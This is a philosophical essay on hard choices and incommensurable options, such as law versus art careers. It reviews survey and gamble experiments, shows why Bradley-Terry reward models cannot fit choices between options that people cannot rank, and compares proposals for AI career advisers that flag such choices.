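The small-improvement argument relies on judgments that philosophers expect other people to share. Raz saw no reason to call either career better, and he thought a slight improvement to one would not change this. A survey can show whether his reaction is common, but not whether he was right about the careers.

### A survey about lawyers and artists

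Messerli and Reuter (2016), in *Hard cases of comparison*, describe their work as the first empirical study of such cases. They recruited people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and asked 99 of them to imagine choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and a successful career as an artist. Participants could answer that the legal career was better, worse, or neither. Participants then compared the artistic career with a legal career that had two extra days of holiday, and finally compared the two legal careers. A separate group of 97 answered the same questions about jobs at two successful New York law firms.

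| | Lawyer or artist | Two law firms |
|---|---|---|
| Called neither better at first | 42 of 99 | 92 of 97 |
| Still called neither better after the extra holiday | 33 of those 42 | 9 of those 92 |

People who thought neither law firm was better nearly always took the one with more holiday, as they should if the jobs were equally good. The extra holiday did not sway most of those who thought neither law nor art was better. A second study compared a weekly evening with friends to a weekly session of sport, with one dollar as the improvement. Of the people who had called neither better, 60 percent still did so after the dollar was added. When the choice was between two fitness clubs, 77 percent of such people chose the option with the extra dollar.

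This is good evidence that people distinguish hard choices from ties. Messerli and Reuter also say that a majority of people "violate transitivity" in hard cases, but that majority is 20 of the 33 people who had already given the first two answers, so about a fifth of the original 99 accepted all three premises of the argument. The other 13 of the 33 said that the extra holiday did not make the legal career better, so for them the test never included an improvement. The 20 also need not have contradicted themselves, because the principle they broke treats "not worse than" as "at least as good as", which is right only if completeness is true.

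The survey is less able to rule out ignorance, because respondents weren't able to answer "I don't know". Messerli and Reuter reply that people know what sport and evenings with friends are like, and that it is implausible that they would still fail to detect their own preferences after an improvement. But, as in the vampire example, someone who can't tell which option is far better will hesitate just as much after a small improvement.

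In a third study, Messerli and Reuter tested whether people treat hard pairs as incomparable. Of 155 people, 71 said that a career as a lawyer was neither better nor worse than one as an architect. Messerli and Reuter asked them how many extra days of holiday, up to 21, one of the professions would have to offer before they would choose it. The average answer was about nine. If the careers were exactly equal, one day would be enough, so this is further evidence that small improvements do not settle such choices.

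The participants also rated how important holidays were to them. Messerli and Reuter reason that if the careers were incomparable, anyone who accepted an offer would really be choosing the holidays, so people who cared more about holidays would ask for fewer days. They found almost no correlation (−0.07) and took this to favour parity or rough equality. The inference is doubtful, because a defender of parity should also expect people who care more about holidays to ask for fewer days. In the two-good example, the writer's life needed just over three extra units of enjoyment to become better than the doctor's, and a person who got twice as much enjoyment from each day off would need half as many days to reach that amount.

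### Gambles on the word of the day

Economists have asked a similar question about preferences, with real money at stake. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) had each participant compare 25 gambles with each of two fixed ones. The gambles paid one sum if a dictionary's word of the day three days later was a verb, and another sum if it was not. Participants could rank the first gamble higher, rank the second higher, rank the two exactly the same, or say they didn't know how they ranked them.

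People need a reason to answer such questions honestly. Nielsen and Rigotti told participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes from their answers and then pick a gamble for them in a question they would never see. The algorithm would ignore any pair marked "I don't know", so participants who were unsure had a reason to say so, since a guess might mislead it.

In the main sample of 639 people, 39 percent said "I don't know" at least once, but they gave this answer in only about 3 percent of all comparisons. They also distinguished it from "exactly the same". When a gamble appeared against itself, 93 percent of people ranked the two the same and fewer than 1 percent said they did not know. People tended to call gambles the same when the sums were close and to say "I don't know" when the sums were far apart, as defenders of incommensurability would predict.

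Doubt about the odds explains little of the participants' hesitation. About half were unsure how likely a verb was, and 43 percent of them used "I don't know" at least once, compared with 36 percent of those who were sure. When Nielsen and Rigotti told new participants the exact odds, 37 percent still used it at least once. They conclude that most of the hesitation comes from people's tastes, in this case how much risk they want to take.

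The theories behind the experiment work like the range of permissible weights. In a model by the economist Truman Bewley, a person ranks one gamble above another only if it does better under every estimate of the odds that she takes seriously. In Robert Aumann's earlier version, the gamble must do better under every attitude to risk she might adopt. In both models, she leaves two gambles unranked if each does better under some of these estimates or attitudes.

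A person who had a definite ranking but could not find it would also say "I don't know." In one check, Nielsen and Rigotti gave 200 new people a choice between two gambles that both paid $14 if the word was not a verb. If it was a verb, each paid a hidden amount, and participants knew that the two amounts differed. One gamble was therefore certainly better, but 36 percent of people said they did not know how they ranked the two. Nielsen and Rigotti rightly treat this as a sign that people use the answer sensibly, but it also means that the answer records ordinary ignorance as well as gaps in a person's preferences.

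### Putting off the choice, or leaving it to chance

Another method is to let people avoid choosing. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) showed participants at the University of St Andrews every menu of two or more headsets from a set of five. The headsets cost about the same but had different strengths, such as a well-known brand or a wireless connection. In half the design, people had to pick one headset from each menu. In the other half, they could answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the experimenters drew one menu for each person and asked for a final choice from it. One person in four won the headset they chose, and winners who had earlier deferred on that menu paid a fee of £1 or 50p.

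About a third of the people who could put off a choice did so at least once. Someone who is indifferent has no reason to pay for a delay, so indifference does not easily explain this. In the first experiment, people may have wanted more information, because they could try on the headsets before the final choice. In the second experiment, they learned nothing new by waiting but put off choices about as often. Doubt about their own tastes remains a possible explanation, since a person may hope that her preference will become clear if she waits.

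In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2019) gave participants a series of choices between a gamble with known odds, which varied across the series, and one with unknown odds. Both gambles paid one of the same two sums. Participants could also leave the choice to a random device at no cost. Someone who merely finds the two gambles equally good should do this only once in the series, since better known odds would break the tie. About half the participants did it more than once.

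A person might also use the device because she likes randomising. According to Costa-Gomes and colleagues, about a third of the repeated users in a second experiment were always willing to pay a small amount for the device, which suggests that they liked randomising. Half were never willing to pay, which fits Bewley's model. Cettolin and Riedl also argue that the pattern does not come from mistakes or people overlooking small differences. In *Difficult Decisions* (2025), Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill likewise find choices that flexible models of complete preferences often cannot explain, and they trace deliberate randomising to a combination of indifference, hedging and incomplete preferences.

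Cettolin and Riedl's results are the least useful for questions about lives. Their participants hesitated because they did not know the odds, and full knowledge would have removed that hesitation. A choice between law and music is supposed to remain hard even when the person knows how each would turn out.

### What happens when people have to choose

Forcing a choice between incommensurable options can make a sensible person look inconsistent. Suppose a woman prefers the improved legal career to the original and cannot rank either against the musical career. If she is forced to choose and settles each of the two hard comparisons by a mental coin toss, there is a one in four chance that she picks the original legal career over music and music over the improved legal career. Her choices then form a cycle, because she also prefers the improved legal career to the original.

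Nielsen and Rigotti tested the effect of forced choice by giving each participant the same comparisons twice, once with the four answers and once with only the two rankings. In the forced version, 4.0 percent of choices violated transitivity. When people could decline, 1.7 percent of their strict preferences violated it, or 3.3 percent of answers if ties are included. In 14 percent of the cases where someone ranked one gamble higher when free to decline, they chose the other when forced.

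Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these reversals reveal gaps in people's preferences that they are unaware of, and if every reversal counts, 98 percent of participants have incomplete preferences. That figure is too high to take at face value, because careless answers were fairly common. When one gamble paid more whatever happened, people ranked it higher only 89 percent of the time. Better evidence is that reversals were most frequent on the pairs where other people said "I don't know" (the correlations were 0.83 and 0.80). Near ties would also make people slip, though, so this does not settle whether the reversals reveal incomplete preferences.

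The headset experiments support the same conclusion, but more weakly than they first appear to. Among people who had to choose every time, 57 percent made choices with no cycles or reversals, compared with 71 percent of those who could put off choices. But a person who makes fewer choices has fewer chances to contradict herself. When Costa-Gomes and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the share of people who would have been consistent by choosing at random, the gap shrank from 14 points to about 4. In their experiment with money lotteries, the two groups were about equally consistent overall.

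Being forced to choose may affect some people more than others. Among the third of participants who scored as most indecisive on a questionnaire, 47 percent were fully consistent when they had to choose and 78 percent when they did not. Among the most decisive third, the two figures were almost the same.

None of these experiments compares whole lives, and only the survey uses careers. People probably have the fewest gaps in their preferences about money gambles and headsets, since they have practice in trading off such things. So the experiments do not show how often lives are incommensurable, but they do show that a forced choice hides a gap in preference or a doubt that people would have reported if they could.

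### How people's choices train a language model

Developers of AI systems collect forced choices in large numbers. The usual procedure for a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, has four steps:

1. The language model writes two answers to the same question.
2. A person, the rater, picks the better answer.
3. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to give every answer a single score, so that the scores predict the raters' picks.
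4. They adjust the language model so that it writes answers with higher scores.

The scores predict picks through a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer X has the score r(X) and answer Y has the score r(Y), the chance that a rater picks X is 1/(1 + exp(r(Y) − r(X))). This chance depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores predict an even split, a lead of 1 predicts that 73 percent of raters pick the higher-scoring answer, and a lead of 2.94 predicts 95 percent.

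### Three comparisons that no scores fit

Suppose a student asks a chatbot which career would be better for her. Answer A recommends writing. Answer B recommends medicine. Answer A+ is A plus some useful advice on getting a first book published. For each pair of answers, 100 raters pick one. They split evenly between A and B and between A+ and B, but 95 of them pick A+ over A. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument, with answers in place of careers.

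If developers fit scores only to the comparisons of A with B and A+ with A, they can match both results exactly. The even split gives A and B the same score, and the 95 percent result puts A+ 2.94 above A. But A+ is then also 2.94 above B, so the reward model predicts that 95 percent of raters would pick A+ over B, when only half did.

Including the third pair does not fix this. The standard method looks for the scores that make the recorded picks as probable as possible. With this formula, those are the scores on which each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. B won 100 of its 200 comparisons, so A and A+ must lie at equal distances below and above it. Call that distance *d*. A+ won 50 times against B and 95 times against A, so its predicted shares must add up to 1.45:

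1/(1 + exp(−*d*)) + 1/(1 + exp(−2*d*)) = 1.45

The solution is *d* ≈ 0.66, which gives A a score of −0.66, B a score of 0 and A+ a score of 0.66.

| Pair | What raters picked | Scores fitted to the first and last pairs | Scores fitted to all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 50% | 50% | 34% |
| A+ over B | 50% | 95% | 66% |
| A+ over A | 95% | 95% | 79% |

No set of scores fits all three results. The two even splits require A, B and A+ to have the same score, but then raters would also have to split evenly between A+ and A. A real reward model is a neural network that computes each score from the answer's text, but a larger network couldn't fit all three results either, because each answer still gets one number.

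The compromise also produces a ranking that is absent from the raters' choices. Raters split evenly between recommending writing and recommending medicine, but the fitted scores put medicine (B) above the plain recommendation of writing (A) and below the improved one (A+). This ranking depends on which answers the raters compared. If the data also include B+, an equally improved version of the advice about medicine, and all the comparisons between the two careers split evenly, then A and B tie again. The predicted share of raters who prefer an improved answer to a plain one is then 72.5 percent, whichever careers the answers recommend. The scores therefore still understate how much better A+ is than A, and they still put A+ ahead of B even though raters split evenly between them.

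Letting raters call a tie does not remove the difficulty. Extensions of the Bradley-Terry model that include ties still give each answer one score and make ties most likely when the scores are close. If A and A+ both score close to B, they cannot score far from each other.

The scores rank answers, though, not lives. If a third answer describes what each career offers and says that neither is better for the student, a rater might prefer it to both A and B. If raters agree about this, a reward model can score that answer highest, and the chatbot will learn to give it. So a complete ranking of answers does not require a complete ranking of careers. The distortion arises when raters have to choose between answers that each recommend one of the careers.

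### What an even split can hide

An even split among 100 raters can occur even if none of them found the choice hard. In the two-good example, if half the raters give enjoyment a weight of 0.6 and the other half give it 0.4, the first half prefer both the original and the slightly improved version of the writer's life to the doctor's, and the second half prefer the doctor's life to both. Everyone prefers the improved writer's life to the original. With a few careless answers, these preferences produce the same three results, though every rater has a complete ranking.

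Developers could distinguish disagreement between raters from hesitation by having each rater judge the same pair several times, since a rater with a settled view would usually give the same answer. If every pair goes to a different rater, the data cannot separate the two. Developers could also fit separate scores to the two groups, which would describe disagreeing raters well but would not help with a single rater who is undecided both between A and B and between A+ and B.

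### What recent papers say about the loss

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that a person who has to choose between options she finds incomparable will appear less than fully rational to a machine that learns from her choices. If she sees the same pair more than once, she may choose at random and so reverse herself, as Nielsen and Rigotti's participants sometimes did. The machine cannot record that she could not compare the options, so it treats the reversal as an error. This can matter later because, on the model of human supervision that Benavoli and colleagues build on, a machine has less reason to defer to a person when it is very confident in its estimate of what she wants and models her as irrational.

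Their result applies to people who settle hard cases differently on different days. But a rater who always settles them the same way, perhaps by picking the answer she reads first or the one that mentions family, will look rational. The reward model will record a firm preference she does not have, and because her choices never reverse, they will not reveal the mistake.

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model a person who judges by several priorities. In their running example, a runaway trolley will hit one of two groups of people. If one group contains a thousand strangers and the other contains her mother, her wish to save as many people as possible conflicts with her wish to protect her family. If the choice is instead between an old sandwich and a plastic bag, neither priority gives her a reason to save either. They call the first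 state conflict and the second indifference. In a forced choice, she has to name one option in either state.

They prove that scoring models such as Bradley and Terry's correspond exactly to a special case of their own model, in which everything a person cares about reduces to one difference in scores and any hesitation is only noise around that difference. Forced comparisons are harmless in that case. The usual method therefore works for people whose preferences have no gaps, but it assumes, without checking, that every rater is like this.

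Flanigan and Si's second objection has no counterpart in the small-improvement argument. Some priorities concern how a system behaves across many cases. For instance, a rater might want a career adviser not to steer women away from medicine more often than men, but no single pair of answers shows whether it does. They show that pairwise comparisons can erase such priorities without leaving any sign that they existed.

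The practical importance of this loss is less clear. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, when people resolved conflicts by a fixed order of priorities, by bias or at random, the accuracy of what the system learned fell a lot on some measures and only modestly on others. Letting them report indecision also reduced the number of questions needed, even when they did not specify whether it came from conflict or indifference. But the simulated people had known priorities and reported their indecision as the model prescribes, whereas Nielsen and Rigotti's participants seem to have had gaps in their preferences that they did not report.

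Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that the problem arises before any data exist, because a system that maximises a single reward function presupposes completeness. Of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. In the two-good example, using one function means fixing a single weight on enjoyment, which settles by stipulation how the lives compare. Some systems keep the objectives separate and list every option that no other option beats on all of them. Wang points out that such a list cannot identify hard choices either. It would include both writing and medicine, but it would also include both options in a choice between preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake, since the cake is better in one respect.

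Wang accepts that large language models can discuss several objectives and call a choice hard. A chatbot trained on single scores can learn to call a choice hard when raters reward it for doing so. But it then learns when raters like to hear that a choice is hard, which may not be when the choice is actually hard. For example, a rater who wants a firm recommendation may reward one even when neither career is better.

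### What "completeness" means in tests of language models

Researchers also put forced choices to language models. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues describe two outcomes to a model and ask which it prefers, with no option to decline. They ask each question repeatedly and in both orders to estimate the probability that the model picks one outcome over the other. They then fit scores to these probabilities, much as developers fit a reward model to raters' picks, and treat the scores as the language model's utilities.

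Mazeika and colleagues assess completeness indirectly, by measuring how decisive a model is, meaning how consistently it picks the same outcome when they repeat or reword the question. They found that larger models were more decisive and interpret this as a sign of emerging completeness. They acknowledge that decisive answers could still be incoherent, so they also check for cycles, which were rarer in the larger models.

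How decisively a model chooses doesn't establish whether its preferences are complete. A model with complete preferences will look indecisive if it is exactly indifferent between many outcomes, because it will split its choices evenly. A model that settles every hard pair by a fixed habit will look decisive whether or not it has any basis for ranking the outcomes. Forced choice also excludes the answer that would count most clearly against completeness, which is that the model ranks neither outcome above the other. An even split then counts as indifference by default.

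The check for cycles is better evidence. A model that answered hard pairs at random would produce a cycle in about a quarter of triples like A, B and A+, so rare cycles suggest that larger models do not often answer at random. These models could still be settling hard pairs by a fixed habit.

The three-pair example suggests a more direct test. An experimenter would find pairs on which a model splits evenly, improve one outcome slightly, and ask again. If the model still split evenly but reliably chose the improved outcome over the original, no scores could represent its choices. This would be true even if each outcome's score varied around an average, as Mazeika and colleagues allow, because an even split still requires equal averages. The experimenter would need to ask each question many times and in different words, because a model that always names the first outcome it reads will also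 split evenly once the order is swapped.

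## How an AI adviser could rank lives it cannot compare

When no set of scores fits a person's choices, an AI adviser still has to answer her question. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang imagines a career app that reports what share of people with a similar psychological profile have succeeded as lawyers and as graphic designers. The user weighs this information and decides for herself. Chang thinks machines that make such choices themselves already exist and will become more common, so it matters a great deal how they turn facts about careers into a ranking.

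Suppose a user asks an assistant for advice on three careers, with the same enjoyment and achievement scores as in the two-good example. A is writing, at (10, 4). A+ is writing with slightly more enjoyment, at (10.5, 4). B is medicine, at (4, 10). Assume for now that the scores are right and that the permissible weights on enjoyment again run from 0.4 to 0.6.

### Three methods for three careers

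The simplest method is a weighted sum. The developer sets one weight, and the assistant calculates a total for each career and ranks the careers by total. Wang describes the same method in self-driving cars, where the software combines safety, comfort, progress and other aims into one score and takes the path with the best score. Engineers tune the weights on test scenarios, and nobody claims the weights express a defensible ethical judgment.

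For the three careers, the order depends on the weight:

| Weight on enjoyment | Order |
|---|---|
| Below 0.48 | B, then A+, then A |
| Exactly 0.48 | B and A+ tie, then A |
| Between 0.48 and 0.5 | A+, then B, then A |
| Exactly 0.5 | A+, then A and B tie |
| Above 0.5 | A+, then A, then B |

An assistant that uses a weight of 0.47 recommends medicine, and one that uses 0.49 recommends writing. Both weights are reasonable, but the user could not tell from either recommendation how easily she could have received the other.

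A second method, Pareto optimisation, needs no weights. It drops any option that another option beats on one good and at least matches on the rest. A+ has more enjoyment than A and as much achievement, so the method drops A and keeps A+ and B. That looks right, but the method also keeps both options in cases that are not hard. In Wang's example, a shopper likes three apples and four oranges exactly as much as one apple and seven oranges. Each bundle has more of one fruit, so the method keeps both, just as it would if the shopper could not rank them. It also keeps B when the alternative is a life at (100, 4), which is better than B at every permissible weight.

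Wang accepts that engineers mostly use Pareto sets to clear away bad options, not to decide among the rest. Wang describes a study in which researchers simulated hundreds of policies for distributing donated livers, found the ones that no other policy beat on every aim, and left the choice among them to policymakers. Wang objects that no later step in the usual process can identify which of the remaining choices are hard.

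Wang's own proposal builds on a model by Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare an undecided person to a jury whose members weigh things differently. The assistant would contain several scoring models, each with its own permissible weights. It ranks an option higher if every model puts that option ahead, treats options as equal if every model ties them, and treats the choice as hard if the models conflict. Here, models with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 both put A+ ahead of A but conflict on A+ and B, so the assistant drops A and leaves A+ and B unranked.

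| Method | A+ and A | A and B | A+ and B | (100, 4) and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, weight 0.45 | A+ better | B better | B better | First better |
| Weighted sum, weight 0.5 | A+ better | Equal | A+ better | First better |
| Pareto set | A+ better | Unranked | Unranked | Unranked |
| Unanimity, weights 0.4 to 0.6 | A+ better | Unranked | Unranked | First better |

All three methods can be seen as versions of one rule, which ranks one life above another if its total is higher at some permissible weight and lower at none. If only one weight is permissible, the rule is a weighted sum. If every weight from 0 to 1 is permissible, it gives the Pareto result. Wang's proposal covers the ranges in between. The rule ranks slightly more pairs of lives than one requiring a higher total at every permissible weight, but the two differ only when totals tie at one end of the range. With two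 goods, the assistant needs only the models at the two ends of the range, because the gap between two lives' totals changes linearly with the weight.

When there are more than two options, the proposal leaves open whether the assistant should compare them in pairs or collect each model's favourite. Suppose the user adds a teaching career, C, at (6.9, 6.9), which totals 6.9 at every weight. A+ scores 6.6 when enjoyment has a weight of 0.4, and B scores 6.4 when it has a weight of 0.6, so neither is better than C at every weight. C is therefore a maximal option in pairwise comparison, and the assistant would keep it. But at every weight either A+ or B scores at least 7.12, so no model puts C first, and the assistant would drop C if it collected favourites. Someone torn between enjoyment and achievement may be drawn to C, but no reasonable weighting makes it her best option.

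### Identifying a hard choice

Wang calls the first difficulty for AI agents the Identification Problem. Agents built to optimise cannot tell incommensurable options from equal ones or from options with a clear ranking. Wang thinks this matters for three reasons:

- **It blocks alignment.** If ethicists all agreed that several weightings were permissible, a system that had to use one weighting would still be out of line with them.
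- **It undermines trust.** People would think something was wrong with Sartre's student if he had found it easy to choose between his mother and the Free French, and they may feel the same about a machine that never finds a choice hard.
- **It makes data about choices unreliable.** A person who goes to Lisbon instead of Barcelona may have preferred it, picked it arbitrarily, or talked herself into preferring it.

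The system's own probabilities would not reveal hard choices either, Wang argues, since an even split can also come from equality or from uncertainty.

The unanimity rule deals with equality, but it has the same difficulty with uncertainty. Suppose a developer believes there is one correct weight but does not know what it is, and so gives the assistant models with weights from 0.4 to 0.6. The assistant computes the same totals and leaves A+ and B unranked, though on the developer's view one of them is better or they are equal. Wang anticipates part of this by distinguishing the proposal from robust optimisation, a set of techniques for making decisions when the correct weights are uncertain. In its usual form, robust optimisation picks the option with the best worst case. Here it would choose A+ over B, because 6.6 is more than 6.4, and C over both. Wang assumes instead that there may be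 no correct weight to be uncertain about. But that assumption comes from the people who build the system, and the conflict between the models is no evidence for it.

A chatbot might learn to recognise hard choices from examples that people have labelled. Wang does not regard a chatbot as a chooser, because the goods being compared, such as seafood in Lisbon and money saved, are not its own objectives. Wang accepts, though, that it could in principle predict which choices people find hard, but doubts that anyone could collect the labels, because few people have a clear idea of incommensurability and a small group of trained experts would not represent the public. This may be too pessimistic, since Nielsen and Rigotti's participants separated "exactly the same" from "I don't know" without any training in philosophy. However, participants also answered "I don't know" out of ordinary ignorance,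 so labels of that kind would not teach a chatbot to tell ignorance from incommensurability, the difference Wang cares most about.

### Resolving it

Even an assistant that correctly flagged A+ and B would face what Wang calls the Resolution Problem. Resolving a hard choice, in Wang's sense, means forming a preference where there was none by deliberating, without learning anything new. Flipping a coin doesn't resolve the choice, because it selects an option without forming a preference. People resolve hard choices by reconsidering their aims and reordering their priorities. Wang knows of no technology that lets an AI agent change its objectives in a similar way. Some systems modify their own reward functions, but only within a framework that human designers set for their own purposes.

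Goodman (2021) had already argued, in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, that AI cannot resolve hard choices and that only people can, by committing themselves. The argument rests on the same point that Wang makes about a single reward function, that giving each outcome one number leaves no room for options on a par. Goodman's example is a hiring algorithm that has to treat men and women fairly. Researchers have proposed more than twenty mathematical definitions of fairness, and some of the main ones cannot, in general, be satisfied at the same time. Goodman thinks the competing definitions are on a par and that it would be unconscionable to let a machine choose among them.

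The need for numerical objectives does not prevent a system from representing hard choices, which weakens the argument from numbers. Each of Wang's scoring models gives every career one number, and the conflict between their scores represents the absence of a ranking. The ensemble does not answer Goodman's separate claim about commitment.

Chang (2025), in *Aligning AI with Human Values*, a draft paper, agrees that current designs leave no room for hard choices but proposes to change the designs. Under her Parity Framework, a machine has four possible outputs: choose the first option, choose the second, flip a coin, or declare a hard choice. Advice to the user might go like this:

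1. The assistant scores each career on each good, using judgments about value. Chang warns against stand-ins. Amazon once built a recruitment tool that looked for applicants like its past hires, most of them men, and the tool marked down CVs that mentioned women's clubs.
2. It compares the careers using ranges of weights. (Chang considers ratios of importance as an alternative.)
3. It ranks A+ above A and flags A+ and B as a hard choice.
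4. The user thinks it over and either commits to something, such as achievement, or drifts into one of the careers.
5. If she commits to achievement, the assistant makes the smallest change to the weights that puts B ahead, and keeps that change for later questions. If she drifts into medicine, it notes that she took B but still treats the pair as hard.

In the example, the smallest change lowers the top of the range of permissible weights from 0.6 to just under 0.48. B then has the higher total at every weight in the range.

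Chang insists that the commitment must really happen. In her example, a hiring committee falsely tells the machine that it has committed to productivity, and the machine then ranks later candidates whom the committee still finds hard to compare. Similarly, suppose the user merely drifted into medicine but the assistant recorded a commitment. If she later asks about two posts at (9, 5) and (5, 9), the assistant will call the second better, although they are still unranked by her own values. Chang adds that even a machine that could predict commitments perfectly would have to wait for them, because on her theory the commitment gives the option its extra value.

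The framework is far from finished. Chang says that engineers are building versions of it based on mathematics by the philosopher Kit Fine, and that there are many difficulties. She also thinks that something like it could be useful to people who reject parity but accept that some rankings have gaps, though they would find it harder to explain why committing is a rational response.

### Doubts about handing the choice over

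Laitinen and Sahlgren, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, doubt that commitment can help robots with hard choices. A robot has no will of its own to commit, and its designers cannot easily commit on its behalf, just as nobody can make a meeting's decision before the meeting. If the designers program the robot always to choose option P over option R, it no longer recognises that choice as hard, and it may still face a hard choice between P and a slightly improved R.

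Whether a commitment creates new hard choices depends on how it changes the range of weights. If the user's commitment to achievement only narrows the range, from 0.4–0.6 to 0.4–0.48, no easy choices become hard, though some hard ones stay hard. A writing career at (11, 4) was unranked against B before and still is. If the commitment instead moves the range down to 0.28–0.48, some easy choices become hard. A writing career at (13.5, 4) was better than B at every weight in the old range, but it is worse at 0.28, so the two are now unranked.

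The doubts about who can commit apply mostly to robots that act without supervision. An adviser leaves the decision to the user, who has a will of her own and whose life is at stake. Laitinen and Sahlgren also worry that parity would make training data hugely complex, because parity is not transitive and developers would have to record it for each pair. The range of weights avoids this, because the assistant can store two scores for each career and work out from them which pairs are unranked. The resulting relation is non-transitive, as parity is.

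Wang objects that handing hard choices back to people can take too much time. A self-driving car may meet many hard choices on one journey, and returning each one to the driver would defeat the purpose of automation and could be dangerous. Wang expects similar trouble in algorithmic trading and some military uses. Chang accepts that her framework would make AI too slow for some jobs, but thinks jobs full of hard choices are unsuitable for autonomous AI anyway. These problems are not serious for a person choosing a career, who makes the choice rarely and has weeks or months to think.

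If handing the choice over is not feasible, the machine could pick at random or be built to resolve hard choices itself. Wang does not choose between these options. Picking at random is fast and takes few resources, but it makes the machine harder to hold accountable, if machines can be accountable at all. A machine that could change its own aims might drift away from human ones and would be harder to interpret. The second option also has a simpler problem in career advice. An assistant that changed its priorities to favour medicine would resolve its own hard choice but not the user's.

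Picking at random is also different when advising someone than when choosing for oneself. Chang holds that a coin flip is never a fitting way to settle options on a par, though it is permissible when the options are uncertain, incomparable or indeterminate. Wang thinks a coin flip is fine for choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona, and Laitinen and Sahlgren think it may be enough for a robot to treat both options as eligible and flip a coin. These views concern a chooser who knows she is flipping a coin. If an assistant picked B at random and recommended it, the user would be led to think there was more reason to choose B.

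### Repeated switching

If an assistant ranks neither career A nor A+, a better version of A, against career B, the user can suffer the same loss as the person who turned down a banking job and later took it without its bonus. The assistant would let her swap A+ for B and then B for A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that she might then pay a little to get A+ back and end up where she started with less money. A weighted sum with fixed weights never allows this, because she would make both swaps only if the weights changed between them.

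Nien-hê Hsieh replies that the reasons for choosing a career are also reasons against constantly switching. A career needs continued effort to succeed, and someone who keeps changing is close to choosing no career at all. Her attitudes may also change once she has chosen, so that the merits of the other career no longer matter to her in the same way. This reply is convincing for someone who retrains every three years, but it does not help a user who has three job offers in the same week and changes her mind twice before signing one.

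Broome's reply covers that case. When she chooses medicine over the better writing career, she also decides against any worse version of that career, so she has already rejected it if someone offers it later. She can still change her mind, and Broome does not think it irrational if this leaves her worse off, so long as she disowns her earlier choice. It would be puzzling for her to stand by both choices. Chang relies instead on commitment, which does not protect a user who merely drifted into medicine. The two replies rest on different views about the will. Broome (2001), in *Are Intentions Reasons?*, argues that intending to do something is not a reason to do it.

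An assistant could follow either Broome or Chang. On Broome's view, it would keep a list of the options the user has turned down. When she asks about moving from B to A, it would remind her that she rejected a better version of A and ask whether she regrets that. On Chang's view, it would lower the top of the range to 0.48 if she had committed to achievement, and B would then beat A outright. Broome's approach is safer if the assistant cannot tell a commitment from a whim, because it does not affect the advice on any other pair of careers. Both approaches require the assistant to remember earlier conversations. An assistant that treats every question as new would permit each swap, even though she would end up with a worse version of A than the one she turned down.

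### A coin toss between careers

The second test involves risk, which most real career choices also involve. The philosopher Caspar Hare, as Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, set out a problem about options that a person can neither rank nor treat as equal. Let B+ be medicine with slightly more achievement, at (4, 10.5). The user can join one of two training schemes, each of which assigns careers by the same fair coin toss:

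| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme X | A+ | B+ |
| Scheme Y | B | A |

Hare thinks she should join X. Both schemes give her an even chance of writing and an even chance of medicine, but X adds a small improvement either way. If the sides of the coin in Scheme Y were reversed, so that heads gave A and tails gave B, her prospects under Y would not change, and X would be better than the reversed scheme however the coin landed.

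If the coin lands heads, X gives her A+ and Y gives her B, and neither is better. If it lands tails, X gives her B+ and Y gives her A, and again neither is better. So she knows before the toss that, either way, X will not give her a better career than Y would. It is hard to see why she must choose X before the toss if she would be free to choose Y's result after it.

Each side relies on a principle that seems obvious. One is that two gambles with the same chances of the same results are equally good. The other is that nobody has to choose a gamble that cannot turn out better than the alternative, however the coin lands. If every pair of careers were ranked or tied, these principles would never conflict here, because whenever the gamble was not better on either heads or tails, the alternative would be at least as good on both, and so at least as good overall. If some careers are incommensurable,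 a person has to give up one of the principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a continuing debate with little consensus.

The weighted totals support Hare's view, at least if the user keeps to one weighting. X's total averages 7.25 at every weight, and Y's averages 7. Y could give her a higher total on both heads and tails only if she gave enjoyment a weight below 0.48 on heads and above 0.52 on tails. That seems an odd way to plan a life, but someone who thinks the weighting is hers to settle can reply that she has not settled it yet, and that either weight will be permissible when she does.

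A developer who adopts the unanimity rule still has to decide where to apply it. If the assistant compares average totals, it recommends X. If it compares the schemes result by result, it leaves them unranked. Comparing averages seems better for an adviser, since a user who asks which scheme to join before the toss has no reason to pass up the improvement unless she expects her priorities to depend on how the coin lands. But it does not prevent the losses from switching, because the careers themselves remain unranked after the toss. *Prospectism and the weak money pump argument* (Peterson 2015) connects the two problems, using "prospectism" as the name for Hare's approach.

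### Who sets the range of weights

Everything so far has assumed the range from 0.4 to 0.6. Chang observes that in practice engineers often choose the weights themselves, adjusting them until a sample of outputs looks right and then applying them to new cases. She thinks this is backwards, because judgments about particular cases should determine the weights, and weights that suit one kind of choice may not suit another. She therefore favours small models, each for a family of choices in which the same goods matter. The goods that matter in a factory manager differ from those that matter in a philosophy professor, and a career adviser would presumably need similar distinctions.

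For the question of which life is best for the user, she has a strong claim to set the range herself. The assistant could ask two questions. How enjoyable would writing have to be before she would definitely choose it over medicine? How unenjoyable would it have to be before she would definitely choose medicine? If she answers 12 and 9, her weights on enjoyment run from about 0.43 to 0.55, and A+ and B remain unranked. If her first answer is 10.4, her lowest weight is about 0.484, and A+ is better for her at every weight she accepts. (These answers may also reflect doubts about what writing would be like, so the assistant should ask about that separately.)

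On a desire theory of well-being, the user's own priorities may settle how much each good counts. On an objective list theory, the user can be wrong about how much enjoyment matters, as the woman bitten by the vampire might be. A developer could then set a wide range of weights and let each user narrow it. The developer would still decide when a user's priorities are unreasonable, but would have much less power than if it fixed a single weight.

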